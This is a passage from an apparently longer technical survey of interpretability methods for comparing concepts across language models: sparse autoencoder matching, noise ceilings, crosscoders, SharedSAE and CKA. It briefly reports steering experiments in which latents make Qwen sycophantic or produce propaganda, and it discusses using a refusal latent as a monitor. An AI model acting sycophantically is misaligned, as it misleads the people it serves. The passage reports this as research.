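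Because of this trend, the high average is limited evidence about abstract concepts. Both models receive the current token as input, so a latent that fires on the word "Tuesday" only requires the network to preserve some of that input. Recognising a harmful request takes much more computation, and the lower correlations for complex latents leave it unclear whether the two models apply such a concept to the same inputs.

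Matched latents also tended to sit at similar relative depths. For example, a latent in layer 3 of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to match one around layer 6 of Mamba's 24. Wang and colleagues also compared the models' induction circuits, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Mamba's circuit is similar to Pythia's, but it often stores information about a token one position late.

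### The arrangement of latents

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether latents relate to one another in the same way in different networks. For example, two networks might both place the "king" latent close to the "queen" latent and far from the "Tuesday" latent, even if the latents' directions differ between the networks.

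They paired latents by correlation, then compared the decoder directions of the paired latents with two measures. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), applied here to latents instead of inputs, measures the distances between latents within each network and checks whether those distances rank in a similar order in both. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main axes of variation, finds the weighted sums of those axes that correlate most strongly between the networks, and averages the correlations. SVCCA is more permissive because its weights can stretch one space to fit the other.

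Most comparisons were between related models: Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, several of Google's Gemma models, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. Similarity was highest in the middle layers. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave 0.70 and RSA gave 0.195, compared with 0.009 and less than 0.001 for random pairings. In the one Llama comparison, at layer 25, the SVCCA score was only 0.3. The first layer of each model showed no significant similarity to any layer of the other model.

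The comparison with random pairings makes it very unlikely that these scores are due to chance, but an RSA score of 0.195 is still weak. Distances between latents in one Gemma model are a poor guide to distances in the other. Agreement is much better under SVCCA, which can stretch the spaces, so these networks seem to share a rough layout with different proportions.

Groups of latents with related meanings often scored well too. Lan and colleagues paired 24 latents for emotions between the two Pythia models, and these had an SVCCA score of 0.83, against 0.15 when shuffled. A group of 228 latents about time scored 0.59, against 0.05. Shuffled scores are higher for small groups, so a high raw score for a small group is weaker evidence of similarity. For 21 latents about countries in two Gemma models, a score of 0.39 was not significantly higher than the shuffled score of 0.17.

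None of these scores measures whether a particular latent has a close counterpart. Lan and colleagues observed that a set of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Similarly, Dhimoila and colleagues found that training dictionaries to translate one network's representations into another's did not reliably produce matching concepts, or vice versa.

### How filtering raises the scores

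Lan and colleagues calculated their main scores from a minority of latents. They removed pairs whose top tokens were punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept a pair only if the two latents shared a keyword among their five strongest tokens. They also dropped pairs in which several latents had the same best match. Typically 10% to 30% of pairs remained, but only 7% did in the Llama comparison.

These choices had large effects. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing the many-to-one matches raised the SVCCA score from 0.03 to 0.35. In a test with two SAEs trained on the same one-layer model, removing the latents for full stops and padding raised the score from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing latents for randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the improvement did not come just from having fewer pairs. But Lan and colleagues adopted the punctuation filter after noticing that pairs of punctuation latents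 lowered the scores, so their results describe a part of each dictionary that they selected because it was likely to match.

The survival rate also does not measure how many latents match. The usual minimum correlation was only 0.1, so some surviving pairs may be poor matches, and the filters discarded some genuine matches, such as two latents that both detect commas. Requiring a shared keyword also favours latents tied to particular words over more abstract ones. Shuffling the surviving pairs shows that the pairing matters, but it cannot correct for this selection, because the shuffled latents have already passed the same filters.

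Best-match scores are biased upward more for dictionaries than for neurons, because dictionaries have so many latents. In Wang and colleagues' study, each Pythia latent had 589,824 candidate matches in Mamba. Neurons in the two models barely correlated under the same procedure, but they aren't a null baseline for latents, which fire much more rarely. A better baseline would use SAEs fitted to an untrained network.

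As a control, Lan and colleagues gave Pythia-70M random weights everywhere except its embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and trained SAEs on the result. When they matched these to SAEs for the real model, the similarity scores were very low, and about 1% of pairs survived filtering. In the main experiments 10–30% usually survived, but those SAEs came from other groups that had generally trained them on far more data. A fairer comparison is with SAEs that Lan and colleagues trained themselves, on 100 million tokens. With those, only 2–4% of pairs survived even between real models, so the rate for the mostly random network was a quarter to a half of the rate for real ones. The pairs that survived in the control probably involve simple latents for single tokens, which an SAE can find even if the network has computed nothing useful.

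### Two dictionaries for one network

Paulo and Belrose measured how often SAEs trained on the same network learn different features. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the SAEs' random starting weights differed.

Because both dictionaries described the same space, Paulo and Belrose could compare directions instead of activations. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular vectors. They found the best one-to-one pairing of the encoder vectors, then did the same for the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

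By this standard, 42% of the latents were shared. The often-quoted figure of 30% comes from a larger test, with about 131,000 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B. Adding more SAEs to the comparison increased the proportion of latents with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activations well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE could easily have concluded that Pythia had no feature for these citations.

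Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell when SAEs had more latents or more of them were active at once, and rose with longer training. Agreement was also higher for ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement for GPT-2, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the company's Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Lan and colleagues used SAEs from this collection for their Gemma 2 comparisons. The shared seed is most worrying when the two networks have layers of equal width, as in their comparison of Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version, because the SAEs could then have started with identical weights, which might explain some of the measured similarity.

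### Which latents come back

A single overlap figure doesn't show which latents are reliable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

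The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The average is much higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions. In both studies, a substantial share of latents depended on the seed.

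Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable latents mattered more to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Deleting random sets of stable latents from the reconstruction did much more damage to both than deleting four times as many unstable latents, a ratio chosen because unstable latents fire less often. Descriptions of unstable latents often mentioned word fragments, while stable latents more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings. This is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for an abstract concept in a student, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular abstract latent is stable. It also seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that latents for word fragments and punctuation match best between models, possibly because the two groups used different kinds of SAE and different measures of a match.

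Some of the disagreement seems to arise because SAEs use different axes for the same region of activation space. The directions of unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than those of stable ones, and the main dimensions from one SAE also accounted well for the unstable directions in another. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by creating 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space and placing 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. They all found the plane too, but latents for its 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe points in a plane.

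Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable latent. The region in GPT-2 was also far from a plane, with about 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole layer. Two networks could share such a region and still differ in many of the individual concepts within it.

As a control, the group trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any latents were stable, but an automatic method found descriptions that predicted many of them well. A convincing description is therefore not enough to show that a latent will reappear.

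Training for longer on more data reduced the disagreement but did not remove it in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, where the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used much less data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors, one per token, and compared each with a reference SAE of the same design trained on 500 million.

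| SAE type on Gemma-2-2B | Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Also cosine of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies its limit across a batch of inputs. The smaller SAEs already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found reproducible latents. The third column is also a weak test by itself. In one pair with a moderate cosine similarity, the first latent responded to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

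These percentages may even overestimate agreement between independent SAEs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably shared a seed.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents under two conditions. As the data grow, training must approach the best possible dictionary, and that dictionary must be unique apart from the order of its latents. More data alone cannot fix a failure of either condition. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the first condition fails, because the loss has many local optima where training can stop. The artificial plane shows how the second can fail.

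### Reading a match rate against its noise ceiling

Across studies, the noise ceiling for matching latents could be as low as 30% or close to 80%, depending on the SAE and the definition of a match. A 30% match rate between two networks would be at the ceiling in the first case but far below it in the second.

Suppose network A's dictionary has 1,000 latents and 250 of them have a match in network B, a match rate of 25%. Now suppose researchers train a second SAE on A and match it to the first by the same rule.

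| | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in A's first dictionary | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Found again in A's second dictionary | 300 | 800 |
| Found in network B | 250 | 250 |
| Match rate divided by ceiling | 83% | 31% |
| Not found again, even in A | 700 | 200 |
| Possible share of latents with a counterpart in B | 25% to 95% | 25% to 45% |

Suppose the match rate between networks A and B is 25%. If the ceiling, which is the match rate between two SAEs trained on A, is only 30%, then the low match rate is mostly a failure of the SAEs, and the networks may share most of their features. If the ceiling is 80%, the SAEs usually find the same latents twice, so a match rate of 25% suggests that the networks differ.

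Dividing the match rate by the ceiling expresses this difference in one number, but it assumes, without support from the data, that latents which fail to reappear in A are shared with B as often as those that do reappear. The last row gives the result without that assumption, if all 250 matches are genuine and come from latents that reappear in A. Any number of the missing latents, from none to all, could then have counterparts in B. With a ceiling of 30%, so many latents are missing that almost any overall sharing rate is possible. The stable latents in GPT-2 differ from the unstable ones in content and importance, which is good reason to doubt that both kinds are shared equally often.

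Chance matches also distort the result. If 150 of the matches in each comparison were accidental, the corrected ratios would be 100/150 (67%) and 100/650 (15%). Network B's SAE adds further error because it may have missed some of B's features. If B's dictionaries are less reproducible than A's, a ceiling measured only on A will be too high.

The ceiling must also use the same measure as the comparison between networks. It would be wrong to divide the 20% of pairs that typically passed Lan and colleagues' filters by the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama, because the first figure depends on correlated activations and shared keywords and the second on the angles between vectors. Wang and colleagues measured their ceilings with the same correlations they used to compare networks, which makes their comparison easier to interpret. Lan and colleagues compared two seeds on Pythia-70M and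 got an average SVCCA score of 0.376 for matching layers, lower than the 0.70 between two different Gemma models. They had trained the Pythia SAEs on much less data, so that score can't serve as a ceiling for the Gemma results.

To check whether a student shares a particular concept with its teacher, researchers can train several SAEs on each model instead of relying on the average. If a latent for the concept appears in nearly all of the teacher's SAEs but is missing from several equally well-trained SAEs on the student, that is real evidence that the student encodes the concept differently or lacks it. If the latent appears in only one of the teacher's SAEs, failing to find it in the student is almost no evidence.

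## Training one feature dictionary for several models

Differences between separately trained SAEs limit how well their latents can be matched afterwards. Researchers can skip the matching step by training one dictionary on several models at once, so that latent 500 is the same latent in every model. But joint training also pushes the models' codes together, so it is harder to tell how much of their agreement comes from the models themselves.

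### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder in a note that they labelled preliminary. It combines several models' activations on the same token into one sparse code, then rebuilds each model's activations from that code. For models A and B with activation vectors h_A and h_B,

z = σ(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b)

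ĥ_A = D_A z + c_A

ĥ_B = D_B z + c_B.

Each latent has a single activation z_i, but it has two decoder directions: column i of D_A and column i of D_B. The two columns can have different numbers of entries, so the models need not be equally wide. The original version minimises

L = ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + α Σ z_i (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖),

where d_i^A and d_i^B are the two directions of latent i.

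Unlike many SAEs, crosscoders usually leave the lengths of the decoder directions free, because the lengths indicate which model a latent belongs to. If a latent helps to rebuild only model A, training should shrink its direction in B towards zero. A simple measure is B's share of the total length, ‖d^B‖ / (‖d^A‖ + ‖d^B‖). Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a slightly different score,

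Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d^B‖ − ‖d^A‖) / max(‖d^A‖, ‖d^B‖)],

and call a latent A-only below 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and B-only above 0.9. Here are four invented latents:

| Latent | Length in A | Length in B | B's share | Δ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.45 | Shared |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.98 | B-only |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A-only |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | None |

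The lengths also depend on the scale of each model's activations. Minder and colleagues compared a base model with its chat-tuned version, whose larger activations shifted the scores of shared latents towards the chat model. When models differ in width, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) divides each length by the square root of that model's width before comparing them.

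### Shared features that look exclusive

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder they trained with the L1 penalty described above produced 3,176 chat-only latents. They showed that the penalty can create such latents in two ways even when chat training hasn't introduced a new concept. Earlier researchers had interpreted chat-only latents as concepts that chat training introduced.

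In Complete Shrinkage, the sparsity penalty pushes a feature's base-model direction to zero even though the base model still encodes the feature. This can happen when the feature contributes less to the base model than to the chat model.

The other is Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared feature between separate latents. Suppose both models encode the same feature, with an activation of 1 and a direction of length 1 in each. One shared latent incurs a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that always fire together incur the same total penalty, 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs in which a base-only latent and a chat-only latent had identical directions.

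To detect these artefacts, they developed Latent Scaling. For a supposedly chat-only latent, they take its chat direction and find the multiple β_base that best fits the base model's activations, by minimising

Σ_x ‖β z_i(x) d_i^chat − h_base(x)‖².

They compute β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations. The ratio β_base / β_chat is near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. They also fit the latent separately to the base model's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error. The feature remains in the error after Complete Shrinkage, but after Latent Decoupling it appears in the reconstruction because other latents have supplied it. Most of the 3,176 latents failed these checks.

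A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoids both problems. It limits the number of active latents without penalising the lengths of their directions, so it doesn't force a small base direction to zero. In the example, the shared latent counts as one towards the limit, while the split pair counts as two. Most of the chat-only latents in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder passed the same checks.

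They also tested whether these latents affect behaviour. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the output was from the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ into two halves by score. Over the first few tokens of a response, the higher-scoring half reduced this distance by 50% and the other half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by Δ did not identify the ones that affected behaviour.

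All the BatchTopK latents combined closed only 59% of the gap between the models over full responses, so the dictionary left out much of the difference. Minder and colleagues also could not distinguish features that chat training had created from existing features that now fired on different inputs.

### Exclusive features that look shared

Crosscoders can also be biased toward shared latents. A latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations lowers two error terms, while a latent exclusive to one model lowers only one, so a crosscoder with a limited number of latents tends to learn shared ones first. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, found that exclusive latents also tend to be polysemantic and to fire often, which makes them hard to interpret.

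*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addressed this bias by reserving latents for each model. Its dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into A-only, B-only and shared latents before training. It reconstructs each model's activations from that model's reserved latents and the shared ones, so an A-only latent gets no training signal from errors in reconstructing model B.

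Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it placed in an exclusive group. They accept this because they want to find worrying differences between models, and a researcher can discard false positives later. False positives are a more serious problem for someone estimating how much two models share.

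They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the first use of crosscoders on models with different architectures. One latent reserved for Qwen controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Amplifying it made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and suppressing it made its answers more truthful. One latent reserved for Llama controlled claims of American exceptionalism. To check that each latent was exclusive to its model, the researchers fitted a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to convert the latent's direction into the other model's activation space. Steering the other model with the converted direction did not produce the same behaviour.

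Jiralerspong and Bricken use "exclusive" to mean that the other model has no direct linear counterpart to the direction. They don't claim that Llama lacks information about the Party's positions. Most of their exclusive latents captured no meaningful difference in behaviour, and the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two of three runs with different random seeds. The researchers chose the number of exclusive latents in advance, so that number is also uninformative.

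The same study provides some of the better evidence that different architectures share features. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found using other researchers' method, which doesn't involve a crosscoder. They identified the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it, then averaged those latents' Qwen directions, weighting closer matches more heavily. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in a very similar way. No single latent was close to the original direction (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the crosscoder had learned a correspondence between the models that extended beyond its individual latents.

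### Agreement by construction

A crosscoder computes one code from the activations of all the models, so each latent fires identically for every model, even if the models differ. For example, if only model A detects sarcasm, A's encoder can activate a sarcasm latent, and the decoder will then also receive that latent when it reconstructs model B's activations.

Dhimoila and colleagues tested how much a crosscoder trained on vision models depends on its joint code. With the joint code, it scored 0.794 for concept consistency, the one-to-one matching of concepts. When each model's encoder had to produce a code by itself, the score fell to 0.000. The high score therefore came from the joint code. The vision models may still share concepts, since training never required the encoders to work separately.

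Finding which of a crosscoder's latents a single model uses is especially hard when two of the models are nearly identical. Yu and colleagues trained crosscoders on a student before distillation, the same student afterwards, and its teacher. The two versions of the student had such similar activations that training determined the sum of their encoders but left the difference close to its random starting value. To see which latents each version used, Yu and colleagues put that version's activations into both student inputs, which cancels the arbitrary difference, and held the teacher's input fixed.

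### Encoding with one model at a time

Universal sparse autoencoders (USAEs), which Thasarathan and colleagues introduced in 2025 for vision models, avoid the joint code. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. At each training step, one randomly chosen model encodes the inputs, and every decoder reconstructs its own model's activations from that code. If model A encodes, the loss is ‖h_A − D_A z_A‖² + ‖h_B − D_B z_A‖², and so on for any further models. After training, a researcher can encode inputs with one model alone.

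Dhimoila and colleagues tested a USAE that scored 0.731 for translating between models' activations but only 0.435 for concept consistency. A dictionary they trained with explicit terms for both goals scored 0.732 and 0.795. The vision models were the same in both cases, so the measured agreement between concepts depended heavily on the training objective. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two models lack common concepts.

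SPARC (Nasiri-Sarvi et al., 2026) gives each model its own code but makes all the codes use the same active latents. It adds the codes together, keeps the latents with the largest totals, and trains each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own. Selecting the latents still requires activations from every model.

### SharedSAE

Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE to work with one model at a time and to accept new models later. They trained it on four base language models from different families, with different tokenizers and one to two billion parameters each: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time, and takes its input from each model at about 85% of the model's depth.

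The method has four main parts:

1. **Token alignment.** One tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Starting from the same point in the text, the procedure keeps extending whichever model's stretch is shortest until all four stretches contain the same text. It then takes each model's activations at the last token of its stretch. Single tokens lined up immediately in 93% of cases.
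2. **Normalised votes.** Each model's encoder produces a code a_m. The procedure divides each code by its length, adds the results, and keeps the latents with the highest totals. Every model uses this set of latents but keeps its own activation strengths. Without the division, Gemma's much larger activations made up 93% of the total and effectively decided which latents fired.
3. **Model dropout.** In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four, which prepares each encoder to work alone.
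4. **Cross-reconstruction.** Each code has to rebuild its own model's activations and also, after rescaling, those of the other three.

The central measurements use "solo mode", in which each model selects latents without access to the others. In this mode, SharedSAE explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in activations, which is 96.6% of the 83.1% explained by a dedicated SAE for each model. Ognev and colleagues also measured how strongly each latent's activations correlated between models.

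| Dictionary | Variance explained | Median correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs, matched after training | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE, joint selection | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| SharedSAE, solo mode | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SPARC, joint selection | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| SPARC, solo mode | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| USAE | 0.76 | 0.00 |

SPARC had the highest correlation of all when the models selected latents jointly, but its median correlation was zero when each model selected latents separately. This is another case of agreement by construction. The zero median understates SPARC's performance, because a large number of rarely used latents pulled it down. With separate selection, the models still agreed fairly well on a core of about 7,600 latents. The correlations for SPARC and USAE also come from shorter training runs than the variance figures, and Ognev and colleagues had to write their own version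 of USAE.

In solo mode, SharedSAE's correlation was 1.8 times that of dedicated SAEs matched after training. Much of this advantage must come from removing the disagreement between separately trained SAEs. When Ognev and colleagues trained two dedicated SAEs on the same Qwen3 model and matched them, the median correlation was only 0.77. SharedSAE's figure across four different models was slightly higher than this noise ceiling. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that the models are 1.8 times as alike as matching suggests.

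The four models also tended to select the same latents. On a typical token, each model on its own selected 128 latents, and 59 of these were common to all four, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The common latents by themselves explained 72.5% of the variance.

### Adding a model to a frozen dictionary

Ognev and colleagues next froze the trained dictionary and attached new models, training only each new model's encoder, decoder and biases. They first left out each of the four models in turn. The left-out model retained an average of 97.9% of its dedicated SAE's performance in solo mode, and its latents correlated with the other models' as well as if it had been included from the start. Qwen3.5-2B, most of whose layers use a different kind of attention, retained 97.2%. An instruction-tuned Llama and a Tencent model both did about as well as with their own SAEs.

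Freezing the dictionary and training an encoder and decoder for a new model reduces the worry that the dictionary fits the original models only because it was trained on them. But freezing determines only when each latent fires in the original models, not its direction in the new model. The new encoder and decoder can still adjust, and they train on the latents selected using the original models, so the procedure still favors agreement between the new model and the original ones.

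In a more restrictive variant, Ognev and colleagues trained only a decoder for the new model, to predict its activations from an original model's latents. This decoder explained 79.5% as much variance as a dedicated SAE for Gemma and 88.1% as much for Qwen3.5. Because the latents were computed without input from the new model, its activations must be largely predictable from another model's latents.

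### One code for related spaces

Even very accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the models have the same features. Suppose model B's activations are a linear function of model A's, h_B = M h_A. Then any dictionary for A also gives one for B, with the same code z and the decoder M D_A. The latents may be A's features, while B's later layers use quite different combinations of the same information. A single latent could also reconstruct two similar but distinct features, such as fur in one network and dog bodies in the other.

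Four models can share a list of active latents without having interchangeable codes, even when the dictionary reconstructs each model well. Ognev and colleagues showed this in an ablation that removed the cross-reconstruction term from an earlier, smaller version of SharedSAE. The dictionary still reconstructed each model's activations from its own code almost exactly as well as before, but the variance that one model's code explained in another fell from 60% to 4%, possibly in part because the codes no longer had compatible scales.

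The full SharedSAE seems to reflect a real relationship between the models. Shuffling the latents among others of similar frequency reduced the correlations to about zero. In artificial data with known concepts, a shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separate dictionaries did when the simulated models shared those concepts, and failed when they did not. Ognev and colleagues also encoded text using only one real model and inserted the decoded activations into another. This recovered 94% of the predictive performance that the second model loses when its activations are replaced by their average. The second model's own code recovered 95% to 97%.

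Some of this agreement probably comes from simple latents for single tokens, as it did when researchers matched SAEs after training. Also training the dictionary on a network with random weights would show how much of the agreement these latents explain.

Other evidence for shared features comes from measurements that training did not directly improve.

| Measurement | Result for SharedSAE | Did training optimise it? |
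|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding each model | 96.6% of dedicated SAEs | Yes |
| Rebuilding one model from another's code | 75% of variance, with joint selection | Yes |
| Selecting the same latents in solo mode | 59 of 128 | Yes, through model dropout and the shared selection |
| Correlated activation strengths in solo mode | 0.79 | Yes, through cross-reconstruction |
| Similar distances between latents' directions | Rank correlation of 0.31, against 0.00 when shuffled | Not directly |
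| Descriptions that carry over between models | Average clarity of 0.85 out of 1 | No |
| Similar effects on the models' outputs | Correlation of 0.48 | No |

Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents and had a language model describe each one. Only about 17% of the descriptions were clear enough in at least one model to count, but these usually fit the other models too. The team also ran a targeted search for more abstract concepts, testing 13 families from earlier interpretability research. Most candidates failed. Those that passed included a latent for positive or negative evaluation that worked in two languages.

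The latents' effects were less consistent across the models. Steering the same latent could shift all four models towards the same concept, but a latent's measured effect on one model's output predicted its effect on another's only moderately well. Ognev and colleagues conclude that similar descriptions do not show that a latent has the same causal role in each model. Even if a student and its teacher shared such a dictionary, researchers would have to test a refusal latent's effect in the student before using it as a monitor.

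## Comparing whole representation spaces and the platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers who match neurons or SAE latents must identify which unit in one network corresponds to which unit in the other. Comparing whole layers avoids this problem. Such comparisons are the basis for most claims about representational convergence, including the best-known, the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues.

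### Comparing relations instead of units

Researchers measure how similar each network's representations are for every pair of inputs, then compare the two tables of similarities. This works even when the layers differ in width. With 1,000 inputs, a layer of 768 neurons and a layer of 4,096 each yield a 1,000-by-1,000 table. In both tables, the entry in row 12 and column 40 is the similarity between that layer's representations of inputs 12 and 40.

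This approach comes from neuroscience, where the matching problem is even harder. *Representational geometry* points out that comparing activity patterns directly would require a mapping between, for example, a brain's neurons and a computer model's units. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Lan and colleagues applied to latents, needs no such mapping when applied to inputs, because it only correlates the two tables.

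### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues brought the same idea to neural networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be one network's activations, with a row per input and a column per neuron, and let Y be the other network's activations on the same inputs. After subtracting each neuron's mean from its column, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

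Here ⟨ , ⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. The table XXᵀ holds the inner product of every pair of inputs. The first form of CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as lists of numbers, so it is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. The second form uses inner products between neurons instead of inputs and always gives the same number.

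In the earlier example of curves and fur, network A and its rotated copy B have a CKA of exactly 1 over the four images. Multiplying the output of A's fur neuron by ten lowers the CKA between the original A and the stretched version to 0.71.

CKA can also be very high when one network lacks a feature that the other has. Suppose a third network has the same enlarged fur neuron, but its other neuron responds to reddish colours instead of curves, so it fires for the cat and the brick. Redness and curvature are uncorrelated across the four images. CKA between this network and the stretched version of A is still 0.9999, because the fur neuron accounts for almost all the variation in both.

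Kornblith and colleagues derived the general form of this weighting. They split each representation into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. CKA weights each pair of components, one from each network, by the variance that the two components explain. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that duplicated and redundant features also distort raw linear CKA, so even networks that align exactly by that paper's definition may not score highly.

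### What each measure ignores

Klabunde and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore exactly the changes that leave two representations equivalent for the researcher's purpose. The common measures differ mainly in how they treat stretching.

| Measure | Ignores rotation? | Ignores uniform rescaling? | Ignores any invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, correlating Euclidean distances | Yes | Yes | No |
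| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mutual kNN, using Euclidean distances | Yes | Yes | No |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same subspace |

The entries for RSA and mutual kNN depend on how the researcher measures closeness within each network. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) correlates weighted sums of each layer's main directions, usually those that explain 99% of its variance. The weights can undo most stretching, but a stretch can also change which directions fall within the 99% cutoff, so the last entry is conditional.

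Besides the failure with too few inputs, Kornblith and colleagues gave two reasons why a similarity measure should not ignore every linear map. First, networks trained from different random weights tend to have similar large principal components, so they share the relative scale of directions. Second, scale affects training, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions of greatest variance, at least in linear models.

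As a sanity check, they then trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random weights and, for each layer of one copy, looked for the most similar layer of another. A good measure should pick the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time, while two versions of SVCCA did so 9.9% and 15.1% of the time. In transformers, all the measures did reasonably well. The test shows that CKA can distinguish layers, but the layers it matches may still differ a lot.

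Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) had used a stricter measure and found much less similarity between networks like these. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, they compared networks with identical architectures but different starting weights. They looked for a set of neurons in each network such that every neuron in one set was almost a weighted sum of the neurons in the other. Very little matched in almost all convolutional layers.

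These results are compatible. The subspace test requires a neuron's whole pattern of activation to be reproducible, including its small variations, whereas CKA gives most weight to the largest components. Kornblith and colleagues found that the directions two classifiers shared were mainly the largest ones. In the 64-unit second-to-last layer, the shared part had only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Raghu and colleagues found something similar within a single network, where 25 of 512 SVCCA directions were enough for nearly full accuracy. Two networks can therefore share most of what they need for their task while the rest of their activations differ.

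### Mutual nearest neighbours on five points

Huh and colleagues mostly used a measure that considers only which inputs lie closest together. For each input i, let S_A(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in network A, not counting i itself, and define S_B(i) in the same way. The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, or mutual kNN, is the average share of neighbours in common:

mutual kNN = (1/n) Σ_i |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k,

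where n is the number of inputs and |…| counts the members of a set.

This example uses five invented photographs and k = 2. Network A has one neuron, which arranges the photographs by the kind of thing they show. Network B has two neurons and is more sensitive to the setting. The cat and the dog are indoors, and the subjects of the other three photographs are outdoors.

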